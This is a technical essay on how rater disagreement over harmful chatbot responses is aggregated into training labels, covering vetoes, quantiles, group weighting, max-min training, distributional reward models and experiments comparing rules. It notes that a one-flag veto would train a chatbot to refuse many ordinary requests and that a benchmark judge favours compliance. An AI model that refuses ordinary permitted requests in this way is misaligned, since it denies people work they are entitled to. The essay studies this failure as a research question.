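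Reserving one of three rater places for the group ensures that it is represented, but it can still be outvoted. If the other two raters always come from outside the group, the group loses every majority vote on these responses, including the 10% it would have won by chance with randomly chosen raters. With random selection, it takes 14 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 20% of the pool, and 29 raters for a 10% group.

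### Why the scores cannot settle it

Suppose seven of ten raters score a response 1 and the other three score it 5. The right label is 1 if the three misread the instructions, but not if they recognised a coded threat that the other seven missed. A rule that uses only the scores returns the same label in both cases, so if it leaves the label unaffected by a careless 30% of raters, it does the same with a sincere 30%.

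The developer can still choose which mistake to risk. Flagging the response has the lower expected loss when π, the probability that such a block has found a real harm, exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). Xu and colleagues cite evidence that over 30% of the examples in two datasets of chatbot preferences contain disagreement, and that pure error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases. This suggests that dissent is usually sincere, but sincere dissenters can be wrong about harm. Preferences about chatbot replies also involve things like tone and length, on which people can be expected to differ. And an average over a dataset doesn't show which items had careless dissenters.

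### What a veto costs

A veto preserves every objection, including mistaken ones. If each of eleven raters independently flags 5% of harmless items, the chance that nobody flags a given harmless item is 0.95¹¹, or 57%, so a veto flags 43% of harmless items.

Requiring more flags reduces false alarms but also weakens the protection. The last column of the table shows how often a 20% group gets an item flagged on a random panel of eleven when only its members object.

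| Flags required | Harmless items flagged | Items the group gets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 91% |
| 2 | 10% | 68% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 38% |
| 6 (majority) | under 0.001% | 1% |

If raters make mistakes independently, requiring two flags seems better than requiring one, because false alarms fall by three quarters and the group's success rate falls by one quarter. But when an item mentions a sensitive topic in a harmless way, several hurried raters may flag it for the same bad reason.

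The one-flag veto produces the highest share of false flags when harm is rare. If 10% of a batch is harmful and the veto catches all of it, about four in five flagged items are harmless. A chatbot trained on those labels would learn to refuse many ordinary requests.

### Information that can break the tie

If a developer knows who gave each score, they can look at how that person scored other items. Someone clicking at random gives 5s to items of any kind, while a sincere rater's 5s tend to share a subject, such as insults against one religion. This pattern is more useful for telling them apart than how often each rater agrees with the panel. The Dawid–Skene method assumes one true answer per item, so it can misclassify a consistent dissenter as a bad rater.

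**Repeated ratings** help detect random clicking. Someone who picks among five scores at random will repeat a 5 one time in five. If attentive raters repeat their score 80% of the time, three of them are 64 times as likely as three random clickers to all repeat a 5. The test doesn't detect campaigners or people who always press 5.

Group membership can show that dissent isn't random. Suppose a panel of eleven includes exactly three members of some group, and those three are the only raters who gave a 5. If group membership had nothing to do with the scores, this would happen once in 165 panels. But a developer who tries twenty ways of grouping the raters could have up to a 12% chance of finding such a match by luck.

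A rater's written reason is the most direct evidence of whether a rating is an error. Xu and colleagues define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as a misunderstanding of the instructions. If the task was to judge the chatbot, the comment "this is a slur" supports a 5, but "the user was rude" doesn't. Written reasons take time to collect and read, and a dishonest rater can invent one.

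### Weighting groups

If the developer knows each rater's group, the simplest way to use that information is a group-weighted mean, which averages the scores within each group and then combines those averages using chosen weights. Suppose the three raters who gave a 5 in the running example form one group and the other eight, who average 1.63, form another. If the first group makes up 10% of users, weighting each group by its share of users gives 1.96. Weighting the two groups equally gives 3.31.

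The plain mean was 2.55, so weighting the ratings to match the user base reduces this minority's influence. The minority makes up a larger share of the panel than of the user base. Xu and colleagues recommend this reweighting, which survey researchers call poststratification. Equal weighting, by contrast, is meant to give a small group more influence than its numbers would.

That extra weight makes the label more sensitive to one rater's mistake. When the two groups are weighted equally, a member of the three-person group who carelessly gives a 5 instead of a 1 moves the label by 0.67, compared with 0.36 under the plain mean. If the group had only one member on the panel, the same mistake would move the label by 2 points. Weighting can't help on items that the group didn't rate.

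### Helping the worst-off group

A max-min rule chooses the outcome that is best for whichever group does worst. If one group wants a label of 1 and another wants 5, and each group's loss is its distance from the label, the rule returns 3 whether the second group makes up half of the population or 1% of it.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to language-model training. They start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. They then refit each model on its assigned raters' choices and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. While training the language model, they repeatedly find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the language model in that group's favour.

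In the first experiment, a single reward model was trained on two equally large groups of simulated raters and predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Max-min training improved the minority's results. Judged by the minority's preferences, the trained model's win rate against the original was 56% to 60% on three datasets, compared with 45% to 46% for a model trained with a single reward model on the ten-to-one data. The majority's results were about the same or slightly better under max-min. However, each comparison used only 50 prompts, so a ten-point gap on any one dataset could be chance, although the pattern was the same on all three. GPT-4 also simulated the raters and judged the responses.

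An earlier test in the same paper used GPT-2 to write film reviews. In the simulated data, 80% of raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced long, positive reviews, while max-min produced short, positive ones, which satisfied both groups. Safety disputes are harder when one group wants an answer and the other wants a refusal, because helping the worst-off group then makes the result worse for the other.

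Max-min can also make one group much worse off to make another slightly better off. Suppose group A values an answer at 10 and a refusal at 6, while group B values them at 1 and 2. Max-min chooses the refusal, which gives A four points less and B one point more than the answer would. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) instead minimises the largest regret, which is how far a group falls short of its own best outcome. The answer gives A a regret of 0 and B a regret of 1, and the refusal gives them 4 and 0, so this rule chooses the answer.

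Regret also has a technical advantage. Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so group B's rewards would fit its choices equally well if they were all 10 higher. Raising them would change the max-min choice in this example from a refusal to an answer, but it wouldn't change anyone's regret. Both rules still depend on how the developer scales one group's rewards against another's.

### Juries and models of individual raters

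*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide openly who should judge an item, by allotting seats on a jury to raters with chosen characteristics. A model trained on individual ratings predicts how each rater in the dataset would judge the item. The system then draws many juries with the chosen make-up, averages the predictions within each, and returns the median of those averages.

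Because every jury has the same make-up, the result is close to a group-weighted mean. A group with three of twelve seats has about a quarter of the influence. This method improves on ordinary weighting by including the group's predicted votes on items that none of its members rated. These predictions will be least reliable for groups with few raters in the data.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses the jury when a chatbot answers. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, a reward model for each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Each juror's reward is a weighted combination of a few components that all jurors share, so adding a juror means estimating only a few weights. Freedman cites work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate them. In a trial with simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, both the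 make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome. The trial does not show that real people would accept the results.

Modelling raters separately doesn't protect a minority if a majority vote follows. In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier per rater and took a majority vote of the classifiers' predictions. In one of their datasets, 18 raters had checked 27,665 social media posts for hate speech, with about three ratings per post. The vote matched the majority label 91.5% of the time, but its macro-F1, which weights the hateful and harmless classes equally, was only 47.8 out of 100. A classifier that called every post harmless would get the same scores.

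The separate classifiers had still learned something about disagreement, but the final vote discarded it. On all four of the study's datasets, and with both language models tested, the classifiers' combined probabilities were closer to the raters' actual split than those of a model trained on majority labels.

### One true label per group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to remove careless ratings without removing group differences. Their model extends MACE, the method for catching spammers, by giving each item a separate true label for each group. If rater *j* belongs to group *k*, the probability of that rater giving label *a* to item *i* is

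$$\theta_j\,[a = T_{ik}] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a)$$

The bracket is 1 if *a* is the group's true label *T<sub>ik</sub>* and 0 otherwise. θ is the share of the time the rater pays attention, and ξ describes what the rater does the rest of the time. So three raters from one group who agree with each other but disagree with the panel can all count as attentive. A rater who disagrees with both the panel and their own group looks careless.

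Ivey and colleagues simulated five ratings for each of 500 items, drawn from 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another. They varied how many items the groups disagreed on and how often raters answered at random. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority vote, MACE and Dawid–Skene became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of raters' attentiveness correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Raising the share of random answers from 0 to 25% reduced NUTMEG's accuracy on minority labels by about 4%.

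The size of the minority mattered more. Five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that was 30% of raters, but even fifteen were not enough to reach that level for a 10% group. This is partly the sampling problem again, since a 10% group is missing from 59% of random five-person panels. Ivey and colleagues recommend ensuring that each group rates enough items, rather than just collecting more ratings overall.

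The simulation suits the method because each simulated group had a single opinion. On human ratings of politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted different groups' judgments better than models trained on majority votes, MACE labels or raw ratings. On human ratings of offensiveness, which is closer to safety, no method was significantly better than the others.

NUTMEG also can't distinguish a group's sincere view from a mistake that most of its members share, or from an organised campaign within the group. And it returns several labels, so a developer who needs one must still choose. Xu and colleagues suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissents. A dataset could similarly store each group's label beside the one used for training, so later developers could choose differently.

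### Why fairness needs more than one comparison

Ordinary comparison data lack information that many egalitarian aims require. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both have an average value of 2, but anyone who cares about inequality should prefer the first. To tell them apart, a developer has to know how much a response's value varies from person to person.

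Chidambaram and colleagues prove in a few lines that one comparison per anonymous rater can't reveal this. Suppose that half of the raters have reward weights β and the other half have exactly opposite weights, −β. If *x* is the difference in reward between two responses for the first half, the share of all raters who choose the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(x) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-x) = \tfrac12$$

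because σ(−*x*) = 1 − σ(*x*). Every comparison splits evenly, whatever β is. The data would look the same if nobody cared about either response, so no number of additional raters can separate a bitterly divided population from an indifferent one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity, in which a forced choice between two responses hides the fact that some raters have no preference.

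A second comparison from the same person removes the ambiguity. Suppose raters see two pairs, each with a frank answer and a cautious one, and each camp picks its preferred kind 90% of the time. Raters in a divided population will choose the same kind of answer both times in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% in an indifferent population. A developer who can link each rater's choices can therefore tell the two populations apart.

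Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, given enough raters. They also show that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average welfare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average reward, but it makes different assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that every rater's weights have the same overall size, so nobody cares more than anyone else in total. They also let the developer ask about differences between responses in any direction. Adding up the differences that raters choose then gives the direction of the average weights, because the errors cancel. Opposing camps also cancel, which is correct for an average but loses the information about how widely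 raters' weights vary.

Other questions can replace the second comparison. Ge and colleagues show that one graded question, such as whether the rater *strongly* prefers a response, is enough for almost any definition of "strongly". Chidambaram and colleagues recommend asking each rater to pick the best of three responses. If a full answer, a careful answer and a refusal were evenly spaced on one scale, the two camps in the example would pick the careful answer only 10% of the time, while indifferent raters would pick it a third of the time. In both cases, raters would still split evenly on every pair.

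If the developer also records which group each rater belongs to, one comparison per rater can show that the groups disagree, though not how much members of the same group differ.

### Objections to protecting minorities

People in the same demographic group can disagree about what is safe. Saakyan and colleagues found that demographics explain only about 5% of the variation between raters. In the lynching-tree conversation, seven of the 23 Black raters called the reply safe, and NUTMEG would have to treat all seven as careless on that item if "unsafe" were the group's true label. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that groups vary internally and suggest that developers could instead group people by how they rate, though they didn't test this. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that avoids groups by fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's split.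 Demographic quotas for recruiting raters are easier to defend than one label per demographic group, since quotas only assume that groups may see different things.

Some minority views also deserve no deference. Ivey and colleagues cite research showing that conservative raters are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If a fifth of a panel finds a racist threat harmless, a mean or soft label will make the threat look milder. Majorities can be just as wrong, so this objection applies to every rule that counts opinions. A developer can give extra weight to the people a response targets, on the grounds that they know more about the harm and have more to lose. That requires a written policy on who counts as a target, which critics can dispute more easily than a preference hidden in a formula.

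Strict rules don't protect minorities evenly either. When the label is the 80% quantile of the ratings, just over 20% of the panel can get a response marked severe, but a low score requires low ratings from at least 80%. The rule therefore helps a minority that wants a topic restricted but doesn't help one that needs frank information about it, such as gay teenagers asking about sexual health.

Over-flagging can even hurt the group the developer means to protect. People who discuss their own experience of abuse often have to quote it, and a filter that reacts to the quoted words will silence them more than anyone else. Ivey and colleagues found a similar problem in their offensiveness data, where some raters marked encouraging statements as offensive for containing vulgar language. The remedy is to ask members of the group how bad it would be to see the response and how bad it would be to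 lose it. If they say the two are equally bad, *c* is 1, and a minority's objection no longer justifies flagging that kind of response.

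## What a reward model can learn from the full spread of ratings

Majority vote gives a 6–5 split and an 11–0 vote the same label, so a model trained on those labels can't learn which responses raters found borderline. Soft labels keep that difference. How much this helps the model depends on why the raters disagree.

### All labels or majority labels

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out what majority vote costs a simple classifier. In their model, each item has a list of features *x*, and *m* raters judge it independently. Each rater flags it with probability

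$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

where θ · *x* is a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights θ for every rater. The direction of θ, meaning the relative sizes of its weights, determines which items have more than a 50% chance of a flag. Its length determines how fast that chance moves away from 50%. A classifier with the wrong direction flags the wrong items, and one with the wrong length is overconfident or underconfident.

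The developer can fit this classifier to all the labels or to one majority label per item. The table shows, up to constant factors, how the results change with *m* when there are many items and the features are bell-shaped.

| | All labels | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, correct model | 1/*m* | 1/√*m* |
| Length, correct model | Correct | Too long by a factor of √*m* |
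| Variance of the direction, wrong model | Stops falling as *m* grows | 1/√*m* |
| Length, wrong model | Off by a constant factor | Too long by a factor of √*m* |

If the model is correct, going from one rater to 100 cuts the variance to a hundredth when training on all the labels, but only to about a tenth when training on majority labels. A majority label helps locate the boundary between safe and unsafe only if the vote could have gone either way. With 100 raters, this is true of items that roughly 40% to 60% of the population would flag. With *m* raters, the width of this band shrinks as 1/√*m*, so a larger panel gives cleaner labels but fewer informative ones. The full set of labels also distinguishes an item that 70% of raters flag from one that 90% flag, while majority vote gives both the same label.

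The classifier is overconfident because it learns the chance that a majority of raters would say "unsafe", not the chance that one rater would. Suppose 36% of a population would flag a response, the same share as in the eleven-rater example. A majority would flag it in 17% of random panels of eleven, but in only about 0.3% of panels of 101. With normally distributed features and a large panel of *m* raters, the classifier's weights are about 0.9√*m* times too large, which would be a factor of three for eleven raters.

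This difference can change decisions. If a missed harm is three times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for blocking is 0.25, so a developer would block the response at 0.36 but allow it at 0.17. Storing probabilities and deciding later how to weigh the two errors therefore works badly if the probabilities come from majority labels.

The developer also can't always correct the error afterwards. Cheng and colleagues prove that majority labels don't determine the length of θ unless the developer knows the panel size and the curve that links scores to flags. Even when the developer knows both, the length gets harder to estimate as the panel grows.

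### When the model is wrong

Suppose some raters are careful and others nearly random. The average chance of a flag then no longer follows the logistic curve. If the developer fits that curve to all the labels anyway, the mismatch adds to each item an error shared by all of that item's raters. Rating more items therefore averages the error out, but hiring more raters doesn't.

Majority labels depend less on the model. As long as every rater is more likely than not to choose the correct side, a large panel will usually choose it too, whatever the exact curve. With enough raters, majority labels therefore give the more accurate direction, although the classifier is still overconfident. To keep both advantages, Cheng and colleagues also propose estimating each rater's curve first and then fitting all the labels using those curves. If the estimates are good, the variance again falls as 1/*m*.

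The size of the gap also depends on the items. If raters are almost evenly split on most of them, majority vote loses little. If raters are almost evenly split on hardly any, the majority labels may have so little noise that some set of weights separates them perfectly. The fit then becomes unstable, and adding raters can make it worse.

Tests on photographs mostly matched the theory. On a dataset of 108 pictures of two similar blue birds, with 39 labels each, using all the labels gave better accuracy and calibration than majority vote. The two methods hardly differed on CIFAR-10H, a dataset of small photographs with about 50 labels each, because raters were unanimous on over 80% of the images. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the 441 images with at most 90% agreement, using all the labels did better than majority vote. The two methods would probably also differ little on a safety dataset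 of obvious cases.

Pavlovic and colleagues tested whether such gains come from the soft labels themselves or from correcting wrong labels. They trained small networks on the same human ratings of handwritten digits, either kept as soft labels or reduced to the most popular answer. On digits that raters disagreed about, their most accurate network scored 70% with majority labels and 74% to 75% with soft labels. They consider the improvement in calibration on difficult images more valuable than the gain in accuracy.

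### Noise or two sets of values

In their theory, Cheng and colleagues treat disagreement as noise around one shared set of weights. Under that assumption, a response that 36% of raters flag is near the boundary, and any of the raters might have flagged it. The assumption is a poor fit for raters who disagree about what counts as harm.

Suppose 60% of raters object only to insults and 40% object only to sexual frankness, all perfectly consistently. Then 40% of raters flag a frank but polite response. With a large panel, its majority label is almost always "safe", so a classifier trained on majority labels learns to ignore frankness. Adding raters makes the classifier follow the larger group's rule more closely. Training on all the labels keeps some weight on frankness. The logistic model is wrong here too, because no single θ describes these raters, but that isn't a reason to prefer majority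 labels, since the result in their favour assumes that raters share a θ.

A developer can measure how much of the disagreement is stable by asking some raters the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves a simple formula for pairwise comparisons. If *D*<sub>different</sub> is how often two raters give different answers, and *D*<sub>same</sub> is how often one rater changes answer when asked again, then

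$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where τ is the persistent part of the disagreement, from 0 (none) to 1 (a permanent even split). If two raters disagree half the time but a rater's own answer changes only 10% of the time, τ is 0.8. The formula assumes that the repeated answers are independent, so a rater who remembers the first answer will make τ look too high. An option to express no preference is needed as well, because repeats don't show how many raters were forced to choose between responses they considered equal. In simulations, only the combination of repeats and a no-preference option reliably showed whether to average the disagreement away, personalise the model or ask for more information.

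### Soft and graded preferences

The easiest way to give a reward model more information is to put the vote share into the Bradley–Terry loss. If a share *p* of raters prefer A to B, and *d* is A's lead in reward, the loss for the pair is

$$-p\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-d)$$

with σ the logistic function. The best lead for the pair alone is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or 0.18 for a 6–5 vote. But the soft label can change only the size of that lead, so two sharply opposed camps can look the same as a panel that finds the responses nearly equal.

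Graded answers can provide similar information when each pair has only one rater. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two and discarded the rest. The paper proposes turning each grade into a number, such as 0.75 for "slightly better", and using it as *p* in the loss.

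This works if the grades are right on average, meaning their expected value equals the share of the population that prefers A. Suppose that share is 0.8. A yes-or-no label is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. If raters can also call a tie, worth 0.5, they can produce the same average by choosing A 60% of the time and calling a tie 40% of the time, which reduces the variance to 0.06. Adding grades of 0.25 and 0.75 can reduce it to 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that when grades are right on average, finer grades reduce a standard measure of how easily a model can fit random noise.

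In their tests, a small Llama model trained on yes-or-no labels chose the better response in 76.7% of pairs from an outside benchmark. Accuracy rose to 80.2% with three grades and 81.0% with five, close to the 81.9% from exact probabilities. But another reward model generated all these labels in a way that satisfied the assumption, so the tests don't show whether human grades would satisfy it.

To make the assumption more realistic, Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This instruction has a serious drawback for safety, because a rater who recognises a coded threat that most people would miss should then report that most people would prefer the threatening response. The rating therefore omits the minority judgment even before aggregation.

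### Rewards with a spread

A reward model can instead predict a distribution of rewards for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 as distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs a mean *r* and a standard deviation *s* for each response, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

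where Φ gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a point. Another version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward levels, so it can represent two camps with nobody in between.

They tested both on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, but the reward model's input didn't include which criterion the raters had used. Then they took jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

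| Reward model | Score used | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | Single reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | Single reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | Single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both | Mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, both | 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Reward levels, both | Mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
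| Reward levels, both | 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the 1% quantile of the predicted distribution, which is low whenever an answer looks good by one standard and terrible by the other. When Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the mean instead, both new models did worse than the standard one. The quantile result is good evidence that a reward model can detect conflicting standards that aren't labeled in its training data, but weaker evidence that it can detect conflicts between people with different values, because the conflict here came from two sets of instructions.

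### Can reward models recognise divided opinion?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured human disagreement directly from the individual ratings behind two datasets of chatbot preferences. In MultiPref, which has four raters per pair of responses, raters took opposite sides on about 39% of pairs after ties and slight preferences were excluded. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five raters per pair, they did so on 24%. Response length was the most common cause of disagreement. Some of the disagreement in MultiPref was about safety refusals, for example whether a chatbot should list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet.

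Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a reward model scores two responses closer together when raters disagree about which is better. If it does, then given one pair that divided raters and one that didn't, the smaller score gap should identify the divided pair more than half the time. It did so less than half the time for every single-score model they tested. Training on all the ratings instead of majority labels didn't fix this. Even on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, it lowered the model's average confidence in its choice from 79% to 67%.

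Models that predicted a distribution did better, at 58% to 65%, and predicted preferences about as accurately. A developer who used them to find disputed responses would still miss many of them. Training the original way, on a mean and spread, did worse on both measures. Zhang and colleagues' version also uses the strength of each preference, counting a lead of less than 0.5 as a tie and a lead of 1.5 or more as a significant preference.

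Disagreement also causes problems in evaluation. Many benchmarks use an AI model as the judge, and Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in one benchmark that their model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the dispute was over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge favoured complying every time. A chatbot whose developer has it refuse whenever anyone would consider an answer unsafe (a veto rule) would therefore lose points on this benchmark for following that policy.

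### What comparisons can't show about spread

In the formula for a mean and spread, adding the same number to every *r* leaves the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every *r* and every *s*. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine the level of the rewards or their common scale. These changes don't affect which of two responses ranks higher, even when ranking by a quantile, but they matter to a developer who wants a fixed cutoff for "too divisive" or wants to compare spreads across prompts.

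When a prompt has only two responses, the share of raters who prefer one also doesn't show which response has the wider spread of ratings. If A leads by 1 and both responses have a spread of 1, 76% of raters should prefer A. The share is also 76% if A has a spread of 1.41 and B has almost none, or the reverse. A cautious developer would choose differently in these cases.

Fang and colleagues add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual responses. One records whether the response clears a low quality threshold τ<sub>1</sub>, and the other whether it clears a higher threshold τ<sub>2</sub>. If *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities of clearing them, and *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the matching points on a standard bell curve, then

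$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Two probabilities are enough to find the two unknowns if the rewards follow a bell curve. The eleven harm scores don't, so the estimates change with the choice of thresholds. Seven of the eleven raters scored the response above 1.5 and four scored it above 2.5, which gives a mean harm of 2.0 and a spread of 1.4. Thresholds of 2.5 and 4.5 give a mean of −0.2 and a spread of 7.8, on a scale that runs from 1 to 5. The model therefore fits polarised ratings badly, even though the spread matters most for them.

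In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the anchors came from another reward model or from AI judges, not from human raters. When trained on MultiPref, models with anchors were 78% to 82% accurate on one benchmark, compared with 72% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels and 73% for a mean-and-spread model without anchors. On a second benchmark, two of the anchored models scored 56% and 58%, below the Bradley–Terry model's 59%. The anchors also gave the models another AI system's judgment of each response, so some of the gain on the first benchmark may come from that judgment rather than from a better estimate of disagreement.

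Another approach trains several reward models together instead of using bell curves. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) requires the models to split on each pair as the raters do, so that if 64% of raters prefer A, 64% of the models score A higher. Finding a perfectly matched set is computationally hard. But for any permitted error ε, there is a set of on the order of 1/ε models that stays within that error, however many raters there are.

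### Training still needs one number

Even if the reward model predicts a full distribution of ratings, the developer has to reduce it to one number, because training uses a single reward for each reply to make some replies more likely than others.

The eleven-rater example has a mean harm of 2.55, and so does a response that five raters scored 2 and six scored 3. Raters were split on the first response and mildly uneasy about the second. If a reward model predicts both sets of scores perfectly and the developer uses minus the harm as the reward, a low quantile of the reward is a high quantile of the harm.

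| Measure of harm | Split response | Mildly uneasy response | Response that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.55 | 2.55 | Neither |
| Median | 2 | 3 | Split |
| Share of scores at 3 or above | 0.36 | 0.55 | Split |
| 80% quantile | 5 | 3 | Mildly uneasy |
| Worst case | 5 | 3 | Mildly uneasy |

These differences can produce very different chatbots after training. In the idealised case where training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(β*r), with β = 2, using the median raises the probability of the split response relative to the mildly uneasy one by a factor of about 7. Using the 80% quantile instead shifts this ratio in favour of the mildly uneasy response by a factor of about 55.

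Fang and colleagues found some support for scoring replies cautiously. They had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. When they used a lower quantile as the reward, they selected better replies, at least according to a separate reward model.

Extreme quantiles depend more on the model being right, though. Eleven ratings contain no direct information about the most severe 1% of opinion. A bell curve with the same mean and spread as the split response's ratings puts that opinion at a harm of 6.3, which is off the scale. If the distribution comes from several reward models instead, their scores also need a common scale before a quantile is taken across them, as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) notes in its own version of the jailbreak test.

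Rewarding a low quantile of the ratings also penalises every kind of disagreement, including disagreement unrelated to safety. Length was the most common source of dispute in Zhang and colleagues' data, so a cautious reward trained on general preferences might mostly teach a chatbot to write medium-length replies. Predicting the spread of harm scores separately would target safety better.

Comparisons alone don't support all of these choices. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that, under mild conditions, comparisons determine a ranking only when it's based on the average or another weighted sum of different groups' rewards. Raising all of one group's rewards equally can change the result of the max-min rule, or of a low quantile across groups, without changing anyone's choices. Distributional preference learning gets a definite answer by assuming that a rater's rewards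 for two responses vary independently, which comparisons between the responses can't confirm. A developer who wants to train on a low quantile therefore needs harm scores or human anchor labels as well as comparisons.

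## Experiments that compare the rules

The most direct way to test aggregation rules is to combine one set of ratings in several ways and train the same model on each result. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 prompt–response pairs. All the prompts concerned gender. The responses came from a chatbot without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

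Each person rated five pairs for toxicity and four other qualities, including helpfulness and emotional awareness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". That gave 5,475 toxicity ratings, or about three per pair. Raters gave different scores on about 85% of pairs, though this includes differences as small as "agree" versus "strongly agree".

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model without a separate reward model, making it more likely to write the better-rated of two responses and less likely to write the other. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but a response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the trained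 models' replies from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Training label | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average | Mean score, rounded to the nearest category | −0.229 |
| Majority | Most frequent score, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater | One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | The shared score, using only pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

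Ali and colleagues found that keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did, and about six times as much as full consensus did. They suggest that disagreement between raters may be an essential safety signal.

### Is disagreement a safety signal?

The result for averaging counts against that reading. Averaging discards the spread of the ratings, yet it achieved 95% of the reduction achieved by keeping all the ratings. If the models had learned mainly from the disagreement, averaging should have done much worse. A simpler explanation is that both rules use every rating, which reduces the effect of any one person's odd score.

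The experiment also made a majority unusually hard to reach. Three raters with five options often choose three different scores, and some pairs have only two raters, who may disagree. In both cases the majority rule picks one of the scores at random, which is the same as choosing one rater. This probably explains why those two rules had such similar results. A safe-or-unsafe vote among three raters always has a winner, and three scores always have a median. Either might have done better than the majority rule here, but Ali and colleagues tested neither.

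The rules also produced different amounts of training data. Keeping all the ratings gives up to 5,475 labels, while averaging, majority vote and choosing one rater give at most 1,761. Full consensus keeps only about 15% of the pairs, or roughly 260. Ali and colleagues don't report the size of each training set, but full consensus may have done poorly mostly because it left too few examples. A fairer test would have used the same number of pairs for every rule.

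Averaging and majority vote both give one label per pair, so the 0.071 gap between them is the most informative result in the table. Even this comparison isn't perfectly fair, because DPO can only learn from two responses with different labels, and the rule may affect how many such cases there are.

Another problem is that GPT-4o-mini judged whether replies were toxic, not whether they matched the raters' views. If raters considered a blunt reply acceptable, a model that avoided bluntness altogether could still score better. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on only 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time.

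Some evidence suggests that the models didn't just become bland. Training on all the toxicity ratings also raised the share of emotionally aware replies by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional-awareness ratings did (0.083). Scores on a general-knowledge test changed by less than three percentage points for every model. But neither test shows whether the models began refusing reasonable requests.

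The results may not apply to other kinds of harm either, because people disagree about sexist remarks for different reasons than about instructions for making a weapon. The starting models were also uncensored, which left plenty of toxicity to remove. The training method mattered too. When Ali and colleagues trained on toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while a method that gives each reply a numerical reward reduced it by 0.020. The aggregation rules could also rank differently under the second method.

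### Rating scales and groups of raters

Ali and colleagues also tested whether finer scales help. They merged the five toxicity categories into three and then into two, dropping neutral ratings from the two-category version. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five categories, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

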